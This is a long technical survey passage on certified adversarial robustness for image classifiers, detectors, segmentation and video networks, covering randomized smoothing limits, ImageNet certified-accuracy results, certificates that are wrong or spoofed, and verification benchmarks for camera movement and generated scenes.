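Another kind of noise might seem to be the remedy, but several theorems from 2020 limit what it could achieve. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, consider noise that consists of independent draws from one symmetric, continuous distribution, with standard deviation σ. If an image has d values and p_A is at least one half, the L-infinity radius that anyone can certify from p_A and p_B is at most

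σ / (2√(2d)) · (1/√(1 − p_A) + 1/√p_B).

For σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99, p_B = 0.01 and d = 150,528, this comes to 0.009, or 2.3 grey levels. Normal noise achieves 0.76 grey levels, so the best alternative of this kind could improve on it by at most a factor of about three.

The proof uses a classifier that depends only on the sum of all input values. Raising every value by 0.003 raises the sum by about 450. The noise in the individual values largely cancels out, so the sum has a standard deviation of only 194. A change too small to see in any single value therefore moves the sum by more than two standard deviations. Uniform noise between fixed limits does much worse for L-infinity distance. Kumar and colleagues show that at the same σ it cannot certify even a hundredth of a grey level.

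Their general bound grows with the noise level σ, so adding more noise is still an option. High-resolution photographs tolerate this to some extent, because neighbouring pixels carry similar information. Cohen and colleagues show that if the classifier f first averages each two-by-two block of pixels, an image with twice the width and height can take twice the noise and receives twice the L2 radius. The implied L-infinity radius then stays the same instead of halving. This helps only if the extra pixels are redundant.

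*Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2020) extends the limit to any noise distribution, including one that varies from image to image. Yang and colleagues conclude that, for large d, label probabilities alone cannot give useful certified accuracy beyond an L-infinity radius of the order of 1/√d. This result leaves the constant open, so it does not give a specific radius for ImageNet. They also describe a result by Blum and colleagues that, under mild conditions, certifying against L-infinity changes requires large noise in the individual input values. They regard this as indirect evidence because it does not directly limit how accurate the smoothed classifier can be.

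These results limit only what can be proved from label frequencies, so networks may still be robust to larger L-infinity changes. The limits do not apply to methods that also use the network's weights, such as bound propagation. For L2 distance, the bound of Kumar and colleagues does not shrink as d grows. A bound by Wu and colleagues, discussed in *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024), contains a factor of 5/√d for L2 distance, but this factor multiplies the radius of a ball that holds most of the noise. For normal noise at fixed σ, that radius grows as √d, so the two effects cancel and the limit is about 5σ at p_A = 0.99 for both small and large images.

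One response is to reduce the number of dimensions before adding noise. *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness* (2023) does this by removing features that carry little statistical information about the data but that an attacker could exploit.

### Certified accuracy on ImageNet

Ordinary classifiers do badly on noisy images, so Cohen and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on images with added noise. In 2020, Salman and colleagues proposed putting a denoiser, a network that removes noise, in front of an existing classifier. The theorem still applies because the denoiser and the classifier together count as f.

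In 2022, Carlini and colleagues used a diffusion model as the denoiser. Diffusion models generate images by removing noise in many steps, but Carlini and colleagues used only one, in which the model estimates all the noise and subtracts it. Hedayatnia and colleagues point out that errors in this estimate produce images unlike those the classifier was trained on. They search for noise that makes the denoised image especially hard to classify and train the classifier on the resulting images.

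The table gives certified accuracy in per cent at each L2 radius. It counts only images that the classifier labels correctly, although the procedure can also certify a wrong label.

| Method | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 | Noisy copies per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | 49 | 37 | 29 | 19 | 15 | 12 | 100,100 |
| Carlini and colleagues, existing classifier | 62 | 54 | 40 | 30 | 23 | 13 | 10,100 |
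| Carlini and colleagues, classifier trained on denoised images | 68 | 59 | 49 | 39 | 32 | 22 | 10,100 |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2025 | 74 | 64 | 56 | 40 | 38 | 29 | 10,100 |

No single classifier achieves all the results in a row, because the best noise level depends on the radius. The 2025 method uses σ = 0.5 for its results up to radius 1.5 and σ = 1 for larger radii. It classifies 79% of unaltered images correctly at the lower noise level, but only 68% at the higher one. In 2019 the figures were 57% and 44%.

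Denoising accounts for only part of the progress since 2019. Hedayatnia and colleagues also used a newer classifier, BEiT-v2, in place of ResNet-50. Cohen and colleagues tested 500 images, but Hedayatnia and colleagues tested only 100, so their lead over Carlini and colleagues' better method is six images at radius 0.5 and one at radius 2.0. Hedayatnia and colleagues describe their results as state of the art, but with so few images the size of the improvement is uncertain.

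Each noisy copy passes through a denoiser with 552 million parameters and a classifier with 87 million, so one certificate takes 20,200 network calls. More denoising steps per copy would require more calls and might not help. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) reports that extra steps introduce further randomness. Averaging five votes instead of using one reduced this effect and raised certified accuracy but lowered clean accuracy.

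### Abstention and delay

Smoothing works with almost any network. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, note that it requires changes only before the input layer and after the output layer, whereas bound propagation restricts the architecture and the training. Smoothing also avoids part of the rounding problem, because f can be the program as it actually runs, including its rounding. But the noise still comes from a random-number generator that only approximates a normal distribution.

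Certification is slow. Cohen and colleagues took 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet image on a single graphics card. A car at 50 km/h travels about 1.5 kilometres in that time. Certifying every frame from a 30-frame-a-second camera would require about 3,300 such cards running continuously. Newer cards are faster, and Cullen and colleagues point out that the noisy copies can be processed in parallel, so more hardware can shorten the delay, but it does not reduce the total computation.

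Predicting a label without a radius takes much less computation. With 100 copies at σ = 0.25, Cohen and colleagues needed 0.15 seconds per image, and the car travels two metres in that time. The vote returned the correct label for 65% of images and abstained on 12%. With 10,000 copies, it was correct on 69% and abstained on 1%. Using only 100 copies reduced accuracy only slightly because most of the abstentions were on images that g misclassifies anyway.

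Certificates computed in advance for test images will almost never cover a new camera frame, because the frame would have to lie within the certified radius of a test image. If a developer uses the quick vote on the road, its 100 copies could also certify the new frame, but the radius could not exceed 1.5σ.

The car also needs a rule for frames on which the classifier abstains. This rule is part of the policy π in the formula for "never collide", and the smoothing theorem does not specify it. Braking, for instance, is not always safe. An attacker can also cause abstentions without exceeding the certified radius R. A change slightly smaller than R can reduce the probability of class A to just over one half. The smoothed classifier g still returns A, as the theorem guarantees, but the procedure often abstains because a sample of noisy copies cannot reliably confirm such a narrow majority. Cohen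 and colleagues suggest certifying a smaller radius within which the winning class keeps a clear margin. For σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.99, requiring at least 80% of the vote throughout the smaller radius would reduce it from 1.16 to 0.74.

Several researchers have tried to reduce the number of noisy copies. *RRISE* (2026) describes methods that use fewer copies on easy images or reuse results from related classifiers, but these methods still run the network on noisy images during operation. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) replaces most of the sampling with calculations on a small set of probabilities. It reports stronger certified robustness than standard smoothing on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with about a tenth of the computation per image. Even with a tenfold saving, each frame would still take about 11 seconds on the 2019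 graphics card.

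## Certified predictions that are wrong

A local robustness certificate proves that a network is right throughout a perturbation set only if the true label stays the same there. The label almost certainly stays the same when brightness changes by one or two steps, but larger changes can alter it. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) demonstrated this on the handwritten digits of MNIST in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*.

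### Digits that change inside the certified region

Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST because it was the only image collection on which networks had become robust to large changes. One network they tested came from Zhang and colleagues, who had proved in 2019 that it labels at least 87% of the test digits correctly under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. Pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), so 0.4 is 102 of 255 grey levels, about 50 times the 2/255 change in the CIFAR-10 results. A change this large can fade a white stroke to 0.6 and draw a new stroke of brightness 0.4 on the black background.

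For each of 100 test digits, a program searched the training images for a similar digit of another class, allowing small rotations, shifts and changes of size. It then changed the original to look more like that digit, as far as the limit allowed. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand, in an image editor that enforced the limit. Forty people each labelled 100 digits, half of which were unaltered. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of the people agreed on a new digit.

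| Changes of up to 0.4 per pixel | Made by the program | Made by hand |
|---|---|---|
| People agreed on a new digit | 37% | 88% |
| Certified network agreed with people | 63% | 12% |

People agreed unanimously on the labels of 98 of the 100 unaltered digits. The network kept the original label on 96% of the program's images. In both columns, the network's agreement with people equals the share of images on which people did not settle on a new digit, as we would expect if the network ignored the alteration.

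The proof by Zhang and colleagues is still valid, but it was a mistake to assume that a change of 0.4 can't alter which digit an image shows. The 88% is how often a person deliberately redrawing a digit can succeed within that limit. It doesn't measure how often such images arise by accident. The success rate also depends heavily on the limit, and was only 26% for handmade changes at 0.3.

### Too sensitive or too invariant

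Ordinary adversarial examples exploit a network that is too sensitive, meaning that it changes its label when the object has not changed. A network can also be too invariant and keep its label when the object has changed. Tramèr and colleagues argue that no certified radius prevents both errors if the distance measure for images does not match human judgement.

They illustrate the disagreement with a photograph of a goldfinch. Replacing the bird with a pineapple changes the image by an L2 distance of 19. Adding random noise with the same L2 norm leaves the bird recognisable. If a network labels the original photograph correctly and keeps that label for every image within a radius just above 19, it will also label the pineapple a goldfinch. If the label is constant only within a smaller radius, the network may misclassify the noisy bird.

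A distance of 19 is far beyond the radii of about 3 that smoothing can certify on ImageNet, but erasing a small object takes a much smaller change. Suppose a distant pedestrian fills 4 by 12 pixels, or 144 input values across three color channels, and each value differs by 0.25 from the street behind her. Erasing her then changes the image by 0.25 × √144, which is 3. If she wears dark clothes at night and the difference is only 0.1, the distance is 1.2. A certificate of radius 1.5 around that frame would prove that the network gives the street the same label with and without her, so it would be wrong in one of the two cases if the label is supposed to show whether a pedestrian is present.

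The experiments on MNIST also show the trade-off. On the digits that people had relabelled at the 0.4 limit, an ordinary network agreed with people 51% of the time. Binary-ABS, which withstands attacks of that size on 60% of the original test digits, agreed with them 8% of the time. These percentages are based on a few dozen digits, but Tramèr and colleagues also trained a series of networks against attacks of increasing size, and agreement with people fell as the attacks grew, even at sizes below 0.1.

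Ordinary test accuracy does not reveal the problem. Tramèr and colleagues explain why with an artificial task, simplified here to two inputs. The first, x1, is +0.5 or −0.5, and its sign is the true label. The second, x2, is +1 or −1, and in the collected data it nearly always has the same sign as x1. A classifier that uses only x2 has almost perfect certified accuracy for changes of up to 0.99. But changing x1 by slightly more than 0.5 is enough to reverse the true label, and the classifier's prediction stays the same.

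In MNIST, the number of bright pixels may be a feature like x2. It predicts the digit 8 fairly well within the dataset, and still does after changes of 0.4, although it has little to do with what makes a digit an 8. Training on rotated and shifted digits made networks agree with people more often, but networks trained to resist large changes still did worse than an ordinary network.

### Constant or correct in the region

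The obvious repair is to prove that the network is right throughout the perturbation set. Write c(x) for the true label of x. Local robustness compares the network's label for every altered image with c(x), so it requires the network to be constant in the region. To be correct in the region, the network must match the true label of each altered image:

for every x′ with distance(x, x′) ≤ ε: argmax f(x′) = c(x′).

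This requires c for every altered image, but nobody can write "contains a pedestrian" as a formula over pixels, which is the specification problem for perception. Anyone who could write that formula would already have a perfect pedestrian detector.

A better measure of distance does not remove the problem. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing a distance that always puts images of the same class closer together than images of different classes is as hard as building a perfect classifier, because one could then store one image per class and give every new image the label of the nearest one.

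*On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2019) compares requiring a constant prediction with requiring a correct one when an attacker may flip a few of an input's n bits. Even the true rule can fail the constancy requirement. If the label records whether the number of ones is odd, flipping any one bit changes the true label, so the true rule fails on every input. For rules that return 1 only when certain bits are all 1, *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) gives a formula for the share of inputs that are close to one with a different true label. With three such bits and all inputs equally likely, half of the inputs are one flip away from a different true label.

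Gourdeau and colleagues therefore prefer correctness, and ask whether a program can learn it from random labelled examples. They call learning efficient if the number of examples grows no faster than a polynomial in n and in the accuracy and confidence required. They find that no efficient method works for every distribution of data, even if the attacker can flip only one bit and the learner has unlimited computing time. The only exceptions are trivial classes, which contain either one candidate rule or two that disagree on every input.

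Suppose one candidate rule copies the first bit, another copies the second, and the two bits are equal in every example, so the examples fit both rules equally well. If an attacker flips either bit, the rules disagree, and any answer the learner gives is wrong under one of them. If a coin toss had decided which rule was true, the learner would on average have an error within one flip of at least half the inputs. Without an attacker, either rule would predict perfectly. The same problem arises with recordings in which the brake light comes on exactly when the driver brakes.

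Assumptions about the data can make learning possible. Gourdeau and colleagues show that rules of the form "all these bits are 1" are efficiently learnable if inputs that differ in one bit have similar frequencies and the number of bits an adversary may flip grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of input bits. If it grows faster, efficient learning fails even when all inputs are equally likely.

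*When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning?* (2022) considers a learner that can also ask for labels on inputs near its examples. If the attacker can alter an example to reach inputs farther away than the learner can ask about, even the "all these bits are 1" rules remain unlearnable without assumptions about the data. For photographs, the corresponding remedy would be to have people label altered images out to the edge of the perturbation set.

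These theorems concern the worst possible distributions, and real photographs may be easier. Still, they imply that any guarantee of correctness based on examples must state an assumption about the data, and someone must defend that assumption. Kwiatkowska, a co-author of the 2019 paper, still lists robust learning among the major challenges in *Provable guarantees for data-driven policy synthesis* (2025), along with methods based on meaning instead of pixel changes.

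### What a certificate tells a user who has no label

Cullen and colleagues object to how researchers describe certificates. Papers usually present the certified radius as a lower limit on the distance to the nearest adversarial example. Strictly, it is a lower limit on

the smallest distance(x, x′) for which argmax f(x′) ≠ argmax f(x).

This expression does not include the true label. If an attacker has already altered x, the nearest input that the model classifies differently may be one it classifies correctly. Cullen and colleagues conclude that a certificate gives no information about whether anyone has attacked the input, and that only the absence of a certificate is a reliable signal.

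Cullen and colleagues give the limiting case of a randomised classifier that returns the same class with probability 0.75 whatever the input. With σ = 0.5, the smoothing formula gives every image, even a blank one, a certified radius of 0.34. Certified accuracy counts only correct labels, so this classifier would score 10% on CIFAR-10, where the ten classes are equally common. The example therefore doesn't undermine published results on labelled test data, and Cullen and colleagues accept that the usual description holds when the true class is known. Their objection applies to deployed systems, where the true class is unknown.

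Certified accuracy still helps predict performance in deployment. If new images come from the same source as the test images, Kaulen's standard CIFAR-10 network should classify at least about 66% of them correctly under any attack within 2/255, but we can't tell from this figure which ones.

A certificate for a single new image also has some value if the attacker cannot have changed the image by more than the certified radius. The original then lies inside the certified region, so the attack cannot have changed the label. But the label may have been wrong even without an attack. Kaulen's network misclassifies 16.46% of unaltered test images. If all of these had certificates of constancy, one certified label in five would be wrong, and for the standard network at 8/255, more than half would be. The real shares are probably lower, because misclassified images tend to lie near a class boundary,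 but certified accuracy does not measure them.

Certificates can help an attacker, since they reveal a distance within which no change to the input will alter the predicted class. *Et Tu Certifications* (2023) uses this information to guide an attack that finds the smallest adversarial change 74% more often than comparable attacks and reduces the median size of the change by more than 10%. Cullen and colleagues recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model.

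They also consider the reply that partial protection is better than none. They agree, but expect the word "guarantee" to make users neglect other defences. They support this prediction about behaviour mainly by analogy with privacy technology, so it is weaker than their point about the definition.

### Spoofed certificates

A large certified radius does not guarantee that an image is clean. Attacked images often lie close to a class boundary, where radii are small, but Cullen and colleagues call using the radius to detect attacks a heuristic without theoretical backing. *Breaking certified defenses* (Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein, 2020) had already presented an attack that defeats this heuristic in some settings.

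The Shadow Attack searches for an image that resembles the original, receives a wrong label and has a large certificate. Against randomized smoothing, it adjusts the image until the network gives many noisy copies the same wrong label. It penalises rough changes, large shifts in average colour, and differences between the changes to the red, green and blue channels. The resulting image looks like the original under slightly different lighting, but can be very far from it in L2 distance. The certificate is technically correct, because the original lies outside the certified region.

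| Images | Noise σ | Mean radius, unaltered images | Mean radius, attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

Ghiasi and colleagues write that the attacked images have larger radii on average than clean images, but this is not true of ImageNet at the two higher noise levels. At those levels, a large radius would still have been some evidence that an image was clean. They tried only ten target classes on ImageNet to save computation, so a fuller search might have found larger radii.

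They also attacked CIFAR-10 networks trained with CROWN-IBP, Zhang and colleagues' certified training method. At 8/255, about 33% of the attacked images received a wrong label with a certificate, while only 28% to 29% of unaltered images received the right label with one. At 2/255, the reported success rate is roughly 15% in the text but 46% to 50% in the table. Ghiasi and colleagues show examples to support the claim that the changes are hard to notice, but unlike Tramèr and colleagues, they report no test with human observers.

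Salman and colleagues' stronger defence, which trains smoothed classifiers on adversarial examples, narrowed the gap. It raised the mean certified radius of unaltered CIFAR-10 images at σ = 0.5 to 0.60, but attacked images still averaged 0.65. Larger L2 certificates would not stop this kind of attack as long as a natural-looking change of lighting can exceed them. Certifying against it would require a perturbation set that describes changes of lighting directly.

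## Moving cameras, object detectors and video

Raising every value of a 224-by-224-pixel photograph by 0.1, as slightly stronger light might do, moves it an L2 distance of 38.8 from the original. That is more than ten times the largest radii that smoothing can certify on ImageNet, yet very few numbers describe the whole change. Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025), in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, write changes of lighting as

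new value = ψ · old value + φ,

where ψ sets the contrast and φ the brightness. A verifier can treat this formula as an extra first layer of the network, with the photograph fixed and only ψ and φ as inputs. The perturbation set then has two dimensions instead of 150,528.

Camera movement is harder to handle because it shifts objects across the image. If a camera has 1,280 pixels across a 60-degree view, turning it by 0.05 degrees shifts the picture by about one pixel. The pixels along the edge between a white wall and a black doorway then change from 1 to 0. If the edge is 100 pixels tall, 300 color values change, and the L2 distance is at least 17. The L-infinity distance is 1, and a perturbation set of that radius contains every possible image.

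### From a movement to bounds on pixels

A geometric transformation, as Estornell and colleagues define it, maps each pixel of the new image back to a point in the old one. That point usually lies between pixels, so the transformation averages the neighbouring values, giving more weight to the closer ones. It then applies the lighting formula.

A thin white stroke on black might appear in a row of three pixels as the values 0, 1 and 0. Shifting it to the right by a fraction t of a pixel gives 0, 1 − t and t. Suppose a detector reports a stroke whenever the second and third pixels add up to more than 0.8. They always add up to 1, so the detector reports the stroke for every shift between 0 and 0.5. A verifier that tracks only the range of each pixel cannot prove this. Over these shifts, the second pixel can be as low as 0.5 and the third as low as 0, so the verifier has to allow for an image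 with values 0, 0.5 and 0. The detector would miss the stroke in that image, but no shift produces it.

DeepG, a method that Estornell and colleagues build on, avoids this by bounding each pixel with linear functions of the transformation's parameters. In the example these functions are exact, so the verifier can use the fact that the two pixels always add up to 1. Under rotation, a pixel's value follows a curve as the angle changes, so DeepG bounds the curve with one straight line below it and another above it. It samples angles to find good candidate lines, then refines them until they provably hold over the whole range. Another method, Semantify-NN, builds the transformation into the network and applies an ordinary verifier to the combined network, but the resulting bounds are often too loose to be useful.

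Transformation-specific smoothing (TSS) randomizes the parameters of a transformation, such as the angle of a rotation, instead of adding noise to pixels, and takes a vote over the transformed copies of the image. If rotating an image twice were exactly the same as rotating it once by the sum of the two angles, the smoothing theorem would give a radius in degrees that doesn't depend on the number of pixels. For random angles with a standard deviation of 10 degrees, a label with 99% of the vote would be safe for rotations up to 23 degrees. On a pixel grid, however, each rotation blurs the image a little and cuts off its corners, so the proof also needs a bound on the difference between rotating twice and rotating once.

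Describing the view from a new camera position requires a three-dimensional model of the scene. No formula applied to the original photograph alone can do this, because the photograph does not show what the move would reveal, such as the space behind a chair.

### MetaRoom

MetaRoom, a dataset by Hanjiang Hu and colleagues, models each indoor scene as a dense cloud of points in space. A program computes what a camera would record from a given pose (its position and direction) by projecting the points onto the image and keeping the nearest one in each pixel. Ladner and colleagues include a benchmark based on MetaRoom in the 2026 verification competition. The benchmark's networks sort images of 32 by 56 pixels into 20 object classes.

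For each instance, the designers allow the camera to slide along one axis or turn about another, within a small range. They project the point cloud throughout that range and record the lowest and highest values of each of the 5,376 inputs. The verifier receives only these limits and must prove that the label stays the same.

α,β-CROWN proved 93 of the 100 instances, found counterexamples to six and left one unsettled. The proofs cover more than the camera movement requires, because the limits let each pixel vary separately, as in the example of the white stroke. For the same reason, the six counterexamples may be images that no camera pose produces. The competition checks only that each pixel is within its limits.

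Ladner and colleagues give 0.00001 metres and 0.00025 degrees in either direction as examples of the permitted movement. With ranges that small, a robot would need 50,000 certificates, laid end to end, to travel one metre and 720,000 to make a full turn on the spot. A larger range would make each proof harder, because more pixels could vary and their limits would be wider. The certificates also assume that the point cloud is accurate and that nothing in the room has moved since it was recorded.

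### Scenes with several moving parts

DeepG transforms a whole image at once, but objects in a scene move separately. Estornell and colleagues divide the scene into parts and give each its own transformation and its own mask, which records how much of each pixel the part covers. For one object in front of a fixed background, the value of a pixel is

mask · object + (1 − mask) · background.

The mask and the object's brightness both depend on the object's position. DeepG bounds each with linear functions, and a modified form of bound propagation handles their product.

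One example is Acrobot, a simulated arm with two links. If the first link's angle is between 45 and 50 degrees, the image shows that link rotated by an angle in that range. The second link turns about its own joint, which moves with the first link. If the first link is 40 pixels long, the joint can shift by about 2.6 pixels horizontally and 2.4 vertically over that range. The two angles therefore determine every pixel, and the method turns a range of angles into limits on the whole image.

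The network here is a controller that chooses an action from the image. Estornell and colleagues pass the image limits through the controller and then through the equations of motion to get a set containing every state the arm could be in at the next time step. Repeating the calculation covers several steps. This is more than local robustness because it includes the camera function h and the motion function g from the formula for "never collide".

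They demonstrate the method on three standard simulations: Acrobot, CartPole and Pendulum. A person sets up the masks and transformations once for each environment, which in these simulations amounts to writing down how the program draws the scene. Nobody can write such a description for an ordinary street, where the number of objects is unknown and a turning car reveals a previously hidden side.

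### Specifications written through a generator

Rain on a windscreen has no short formula either. Some researchers therefore train a generator, a network that turns an image and a few numbers into an altered image, and put it in front of the classifier. If G is the generator and z₀ the typical setting for image x, the property is

for every z with distance(z, z₀) ≤ ε: argmax f(G(x, z)) = y.

The verifier treats G and f as one network and the numbers z as its varying inputs.

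One competition benchmark applies this method to handwritten digits that a generator has sheared (slanted to one side). Another network supplies z₀ for each digit. The combined network has 792 inputs, of which 784 are the digit's pixels and eight describe the shear. α,β-CROWN and five other tools settled all 72 instances, proving 64 and finding counterexamples for eight. Shear has an exact formula, so the benchmark tests the method on a case that did not need it.

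The proof covers exactly the images that G produces. If G never learned to produce heavy rain, the certificate does not apply to heavy rain, however large ε is. G may also produce images that never occur, so a counterexample may not matter in practice. And if G distorts a 4 until it looks like a 9, keeping the original label is an error. Tramèr and colleagues found the same problem with large pixel changes. Estornell and colleagues make a related objection to using generators to verify controllers. Because a trained network produces the images, the computed limits may not contain everything a real camera could record.

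Allowing a set of small pixel changes around each generated image could cover some of the difference between G's images and real photographs. Someone would then have to show that every relevant photograph falls within one of these sets. Tests on collected photographs can support this claim but cannot prove it for new ones.

Another benchmark checks a generator directly. Given a distance and four random numbers, the generator draws a road scene with a vehicle at that distance, and a second network estimates the distance from the drawing. The task is to prove that the estimate stays close to the requested distance. α,β-CROWN proved this for 8 of 21 instances and found counterexamples for 12. A counterexample shows that at least one of the two networks is wrong, though not which, so the pair would give a faulty definition of "a car 20 metres ahead".

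### Numerical outputs and boxes

The networks discussed so far output a label or a small number of control values. A perception system in a car also estimates positions, and requiring proof that an estimated position does not change at all would be too strict. In *Towards Robust Direct Perception Networks for Automated Driving*, Cheng (2019) instead allows a tolerance. His network finds the centre of the car's lane in a photograph, and he counts an answer as correct if it is within a distance Δ of the label. The labels are also imprecise. In very preliminary trials, marking the lane centre twice on the same 1,280-pixel-wide image often gave results ten pixels apart.

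Cheng also moves the perturbation set from the pixels to one of the network's inner layers, where a few numbers summarise the image. If training reduces his robust error to zero, he can prove that any image whose summary is within κ of a training image's summary receives an answer within Δ of the training image's label. Software could check whether a new frame meets this condition by comparing its summary with those of the training images. However, two photographs with different lane positions may have similar summaries, and then the guaranteed answer is wrong for one of them.

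An object detector draws a box around each object and assigns it a class and a confidence score. The usual measure of a box's accuracy is the area it shares with the true box divided by the total area the two boxes cover. A ratio of 1 is a perfect match, and many evaluations count a box as correct at 0.5 or above.

Suppose a verifier has proved that each edge of the predicted box is within one pixel of the true edge. In the worst case, the box is too small on every side. For a car of 100 by 80 pixels, that box measures 98 by 78 pixels, and the overlap is 0.96. For a distant pedestrian of 4 by 12 pixels, it measures 2 by 10, and the overlap is only 0.42. The same bound is therefore enough for the car but not for the pedestrian.

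The verifier also has to combine the edges carefully. The smallest possible shared area for the pedestrian is 20 pixels, and the largest possible combined area is 84. Dividing the first by the second gives a lower limit of 0.24, well below the true minimum of 0.42, because the shared area is smallest when the box shrinks and the combined area is largest when it grows, and the box can't do both at once. Interval arithmetic can give loose bounds on neurons for the same reason, since it combines extreme values that may be unable to occur together.

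### Suppression and matching

Detectors usually propose several boxes for each object. A step called non-maximum suppression removes the duplicates. It keeps the box with the highest confidence, deletes every box that overlaps it too much, and repeats this with the remaining boxes.

Non-maximum suppression can turn a small change in a score into a large change in the output. Suppose a detector produces three boxes in a row, where the middle one overlaps both of its neighbours but the outer two do not overlap. The outer boxes show two pedestrians, with confidences of 0.80 and 0.70, and the middle box has 0.79. Suppression keeps the first box, deletes the middle one and keeps the last. If the middle box rises to 0.81, it survives and removes both of the others, so the system reports one pedestrian where there are two. A verifier that cannot determine the order of the scores has to consider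 every possible order, and ten boxes have about 3.6 million possible orders.

A specification for a whole scene also needs a rule for matching predicted boxes to the true boxes they should overlap. If two people stand close together, a small change can make one prediction fit either of them, and the other person may be left without a box. The specification must also define how to treat predicted boxes that match nothing, since braking for an imaginary pedestrian can also cause a crash.

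The YOLO benchmark in the 2026 competition avoids most of these difficulties. YOLO is a family of fast detectors, and the benchmark uses a version of YOLOv2 with a much smaller internal network. This version takes an image of 52 by 52 pixels and proposes five boxes in each cell of a 13-by-13 grid, or 845 boxes. The property to verify is that the network still detects the original object in at least one box, with confidence above a set threshold. The property covers only the network's raw output, so suppression could still remove that box. It also allows any number of false detections elsewhere in the image.

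Two other benchmarks have no description because the organisers had not yet obtained one. CCTSDB uses a YOLO detector and is named after a Chinese collection of traffic signs. The other is named after the aviation supplier Collins Aerospace. The table gives the results that Ladner and colleagues report for α,β-CROWN.

| Benchmark | Varying inputs | Instances | Proofs | Counterexamples | Unsettled |
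|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO | 8,112 | 72 | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| CCTSDB | 2 | 39 | 11 | 28 | 0 |
| Collins Aerospace | 1.2 million | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 |

α,β-CROWN solved 100% of the Collins Aerospace benchmark by the competition's measure, but all six answers are counterexamples. A tool can find a counterexample by searching through possible images and checking each with a single run of the network. A proof would have to bound the network's output over a set with 1.2 million dimensions, and no tool produced one. The result shows that verifiers can load a network with an input of this size and find its faults, but not whether they could certify a network without faults.

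CCTSDB is easier to settle because only two inputs vary, so a verifier can divide the input set into small pieces and check each one. Four tools settled every instance. A tool's ability to refine its bounds matters far more on YOLO, where SuperSimple, the baseline that never splits neurons, proved only eight of the 72 instances.

### Masks and a guarantee about random perturbations

A segmentation network labels every pixel, for instance as road, car or person. In *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space*, Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025) call a pixel robust if its label stays the same under every permitted perturbation of the image. Their robustness value is the percentage of robust pixels. This value can be high even when a dangerous error is possible. In a frame of 1,280 by 720 pixels, if the only pixels that weren't robust were the 48 showing a distant pedestrian,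 the robustness value would still be 99.995%.

Separate statistical certificates for each pixel give a weak guarantee for the whole image. If each may be false with a probability of 0.1%, the standard bound on the chance that at least one is false reaches 100% at 1,000 pixels. Deterministic verifiers avoid this problem but scale poorly. In an earlier method, Hashemi and colleagues trained a small ReLU network to imitate the segmentation network and analysed the small network with NNV, a deterministic tool. Even then, NNV exceeded its time and memory limits when they allowed perturbations across more of the image.

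Their new method uses conformal inference, which derives limits for new samples from the ranking of old ones. It first runs the segmentation network on randomly perturbed copies of an image and encloses the outputs in a convex region. A "clipping block" added to the end of the network then approximates each output with a point in that region. The approximation error is usually small, even when the output varies a lot. The method measures this error on m new perturbed copies, sorts the errors and takes the one at rank ℓ as its limit. Enlarging the region by this limit gives the final set of outputs.

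The guarantee has two levels of probability. Let W be the distribution from which the method draws its perturbations, and let B be the cumulative distribution function of a beta distribution with parameters ℓ and m + 1 − ℓ. Then, with confidence of at least

1 − B(1 − ε)

over the choice of the m copies, another perturbation drawn from W gives an output inside the set with probability greater than 1 − ε. For example, with m = 1,000, ℓ = 999 and ε = 0.01, the confidence is 99.95% that at least 99% of random perturbations stay inside the set. The statement covers all the pixels together, so it does not weaken as the image grows.

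Randomized smoothing also relies on sampling, but its certificates cover every altered image within their radius, whereas the conformal guarantee covers only perturbations drawn at random from W. Up to 1% of those perturbations may produce an output outside the set, and an attacker would search for them. The method is therefore better suited to sensor noise with a known distribution than to deliberate attacks.

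Hashemi and colleagues tested the method on the street-scene datasets CamVid and Cityscapes, and on scans of eyes and lungs. They report less conservative limits than those from earlier methods. As with image classifiers, a robust label may still be wrong.

### Video and tracks

A video classifier gives one label to a whole clip, such as the activity it shows. In *Robustness Guarantees for Deep Neural Networks on Videos*, Wu and Kwiatkowska (2019) study networks that process each frame and then combine the results in order. They change the optical flow, which records how far each point appears to move between consecutive frames, instead of changing each frame's pixels separately. They seek the maximum safe radius, which is the distance from the original flow to the nearest flow that changes the label.

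To make the search finite, they place a grid over the possible flows. They assume that they know a Lipschitz constant for each class, which is a limit on how fast its score can change. If the winning score leads by 2, and both it and its nearest rival can change by at most 10 per unit of distance, the lead shrinks by at most 20 per unit. The label therefore can't change within a distance of 0.1. With a fine enough grid, checking the grid points also covers the flows between them, and

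smallest distance found on the grid − half a grid step ≤ maximum safe radius ≤ smallest distance found on the grid.

Even the grid is too large to check in full. Wu and Kwiatkowska treat the search as a cooperative game in which one player picks a pair of frames and the other picks which part of the flow to change. A gradient-based search finds label changes and lowers the upper limit, while a systematic search raises the lower one. Both limits are valid whenever the search stops. However, the Lipschitz constants apply to distances between videos, but the grid uses distances between flows. Converting between the two depends on the program that computes the flow, and Wu and Kwiatkowska do not work out this conversion.

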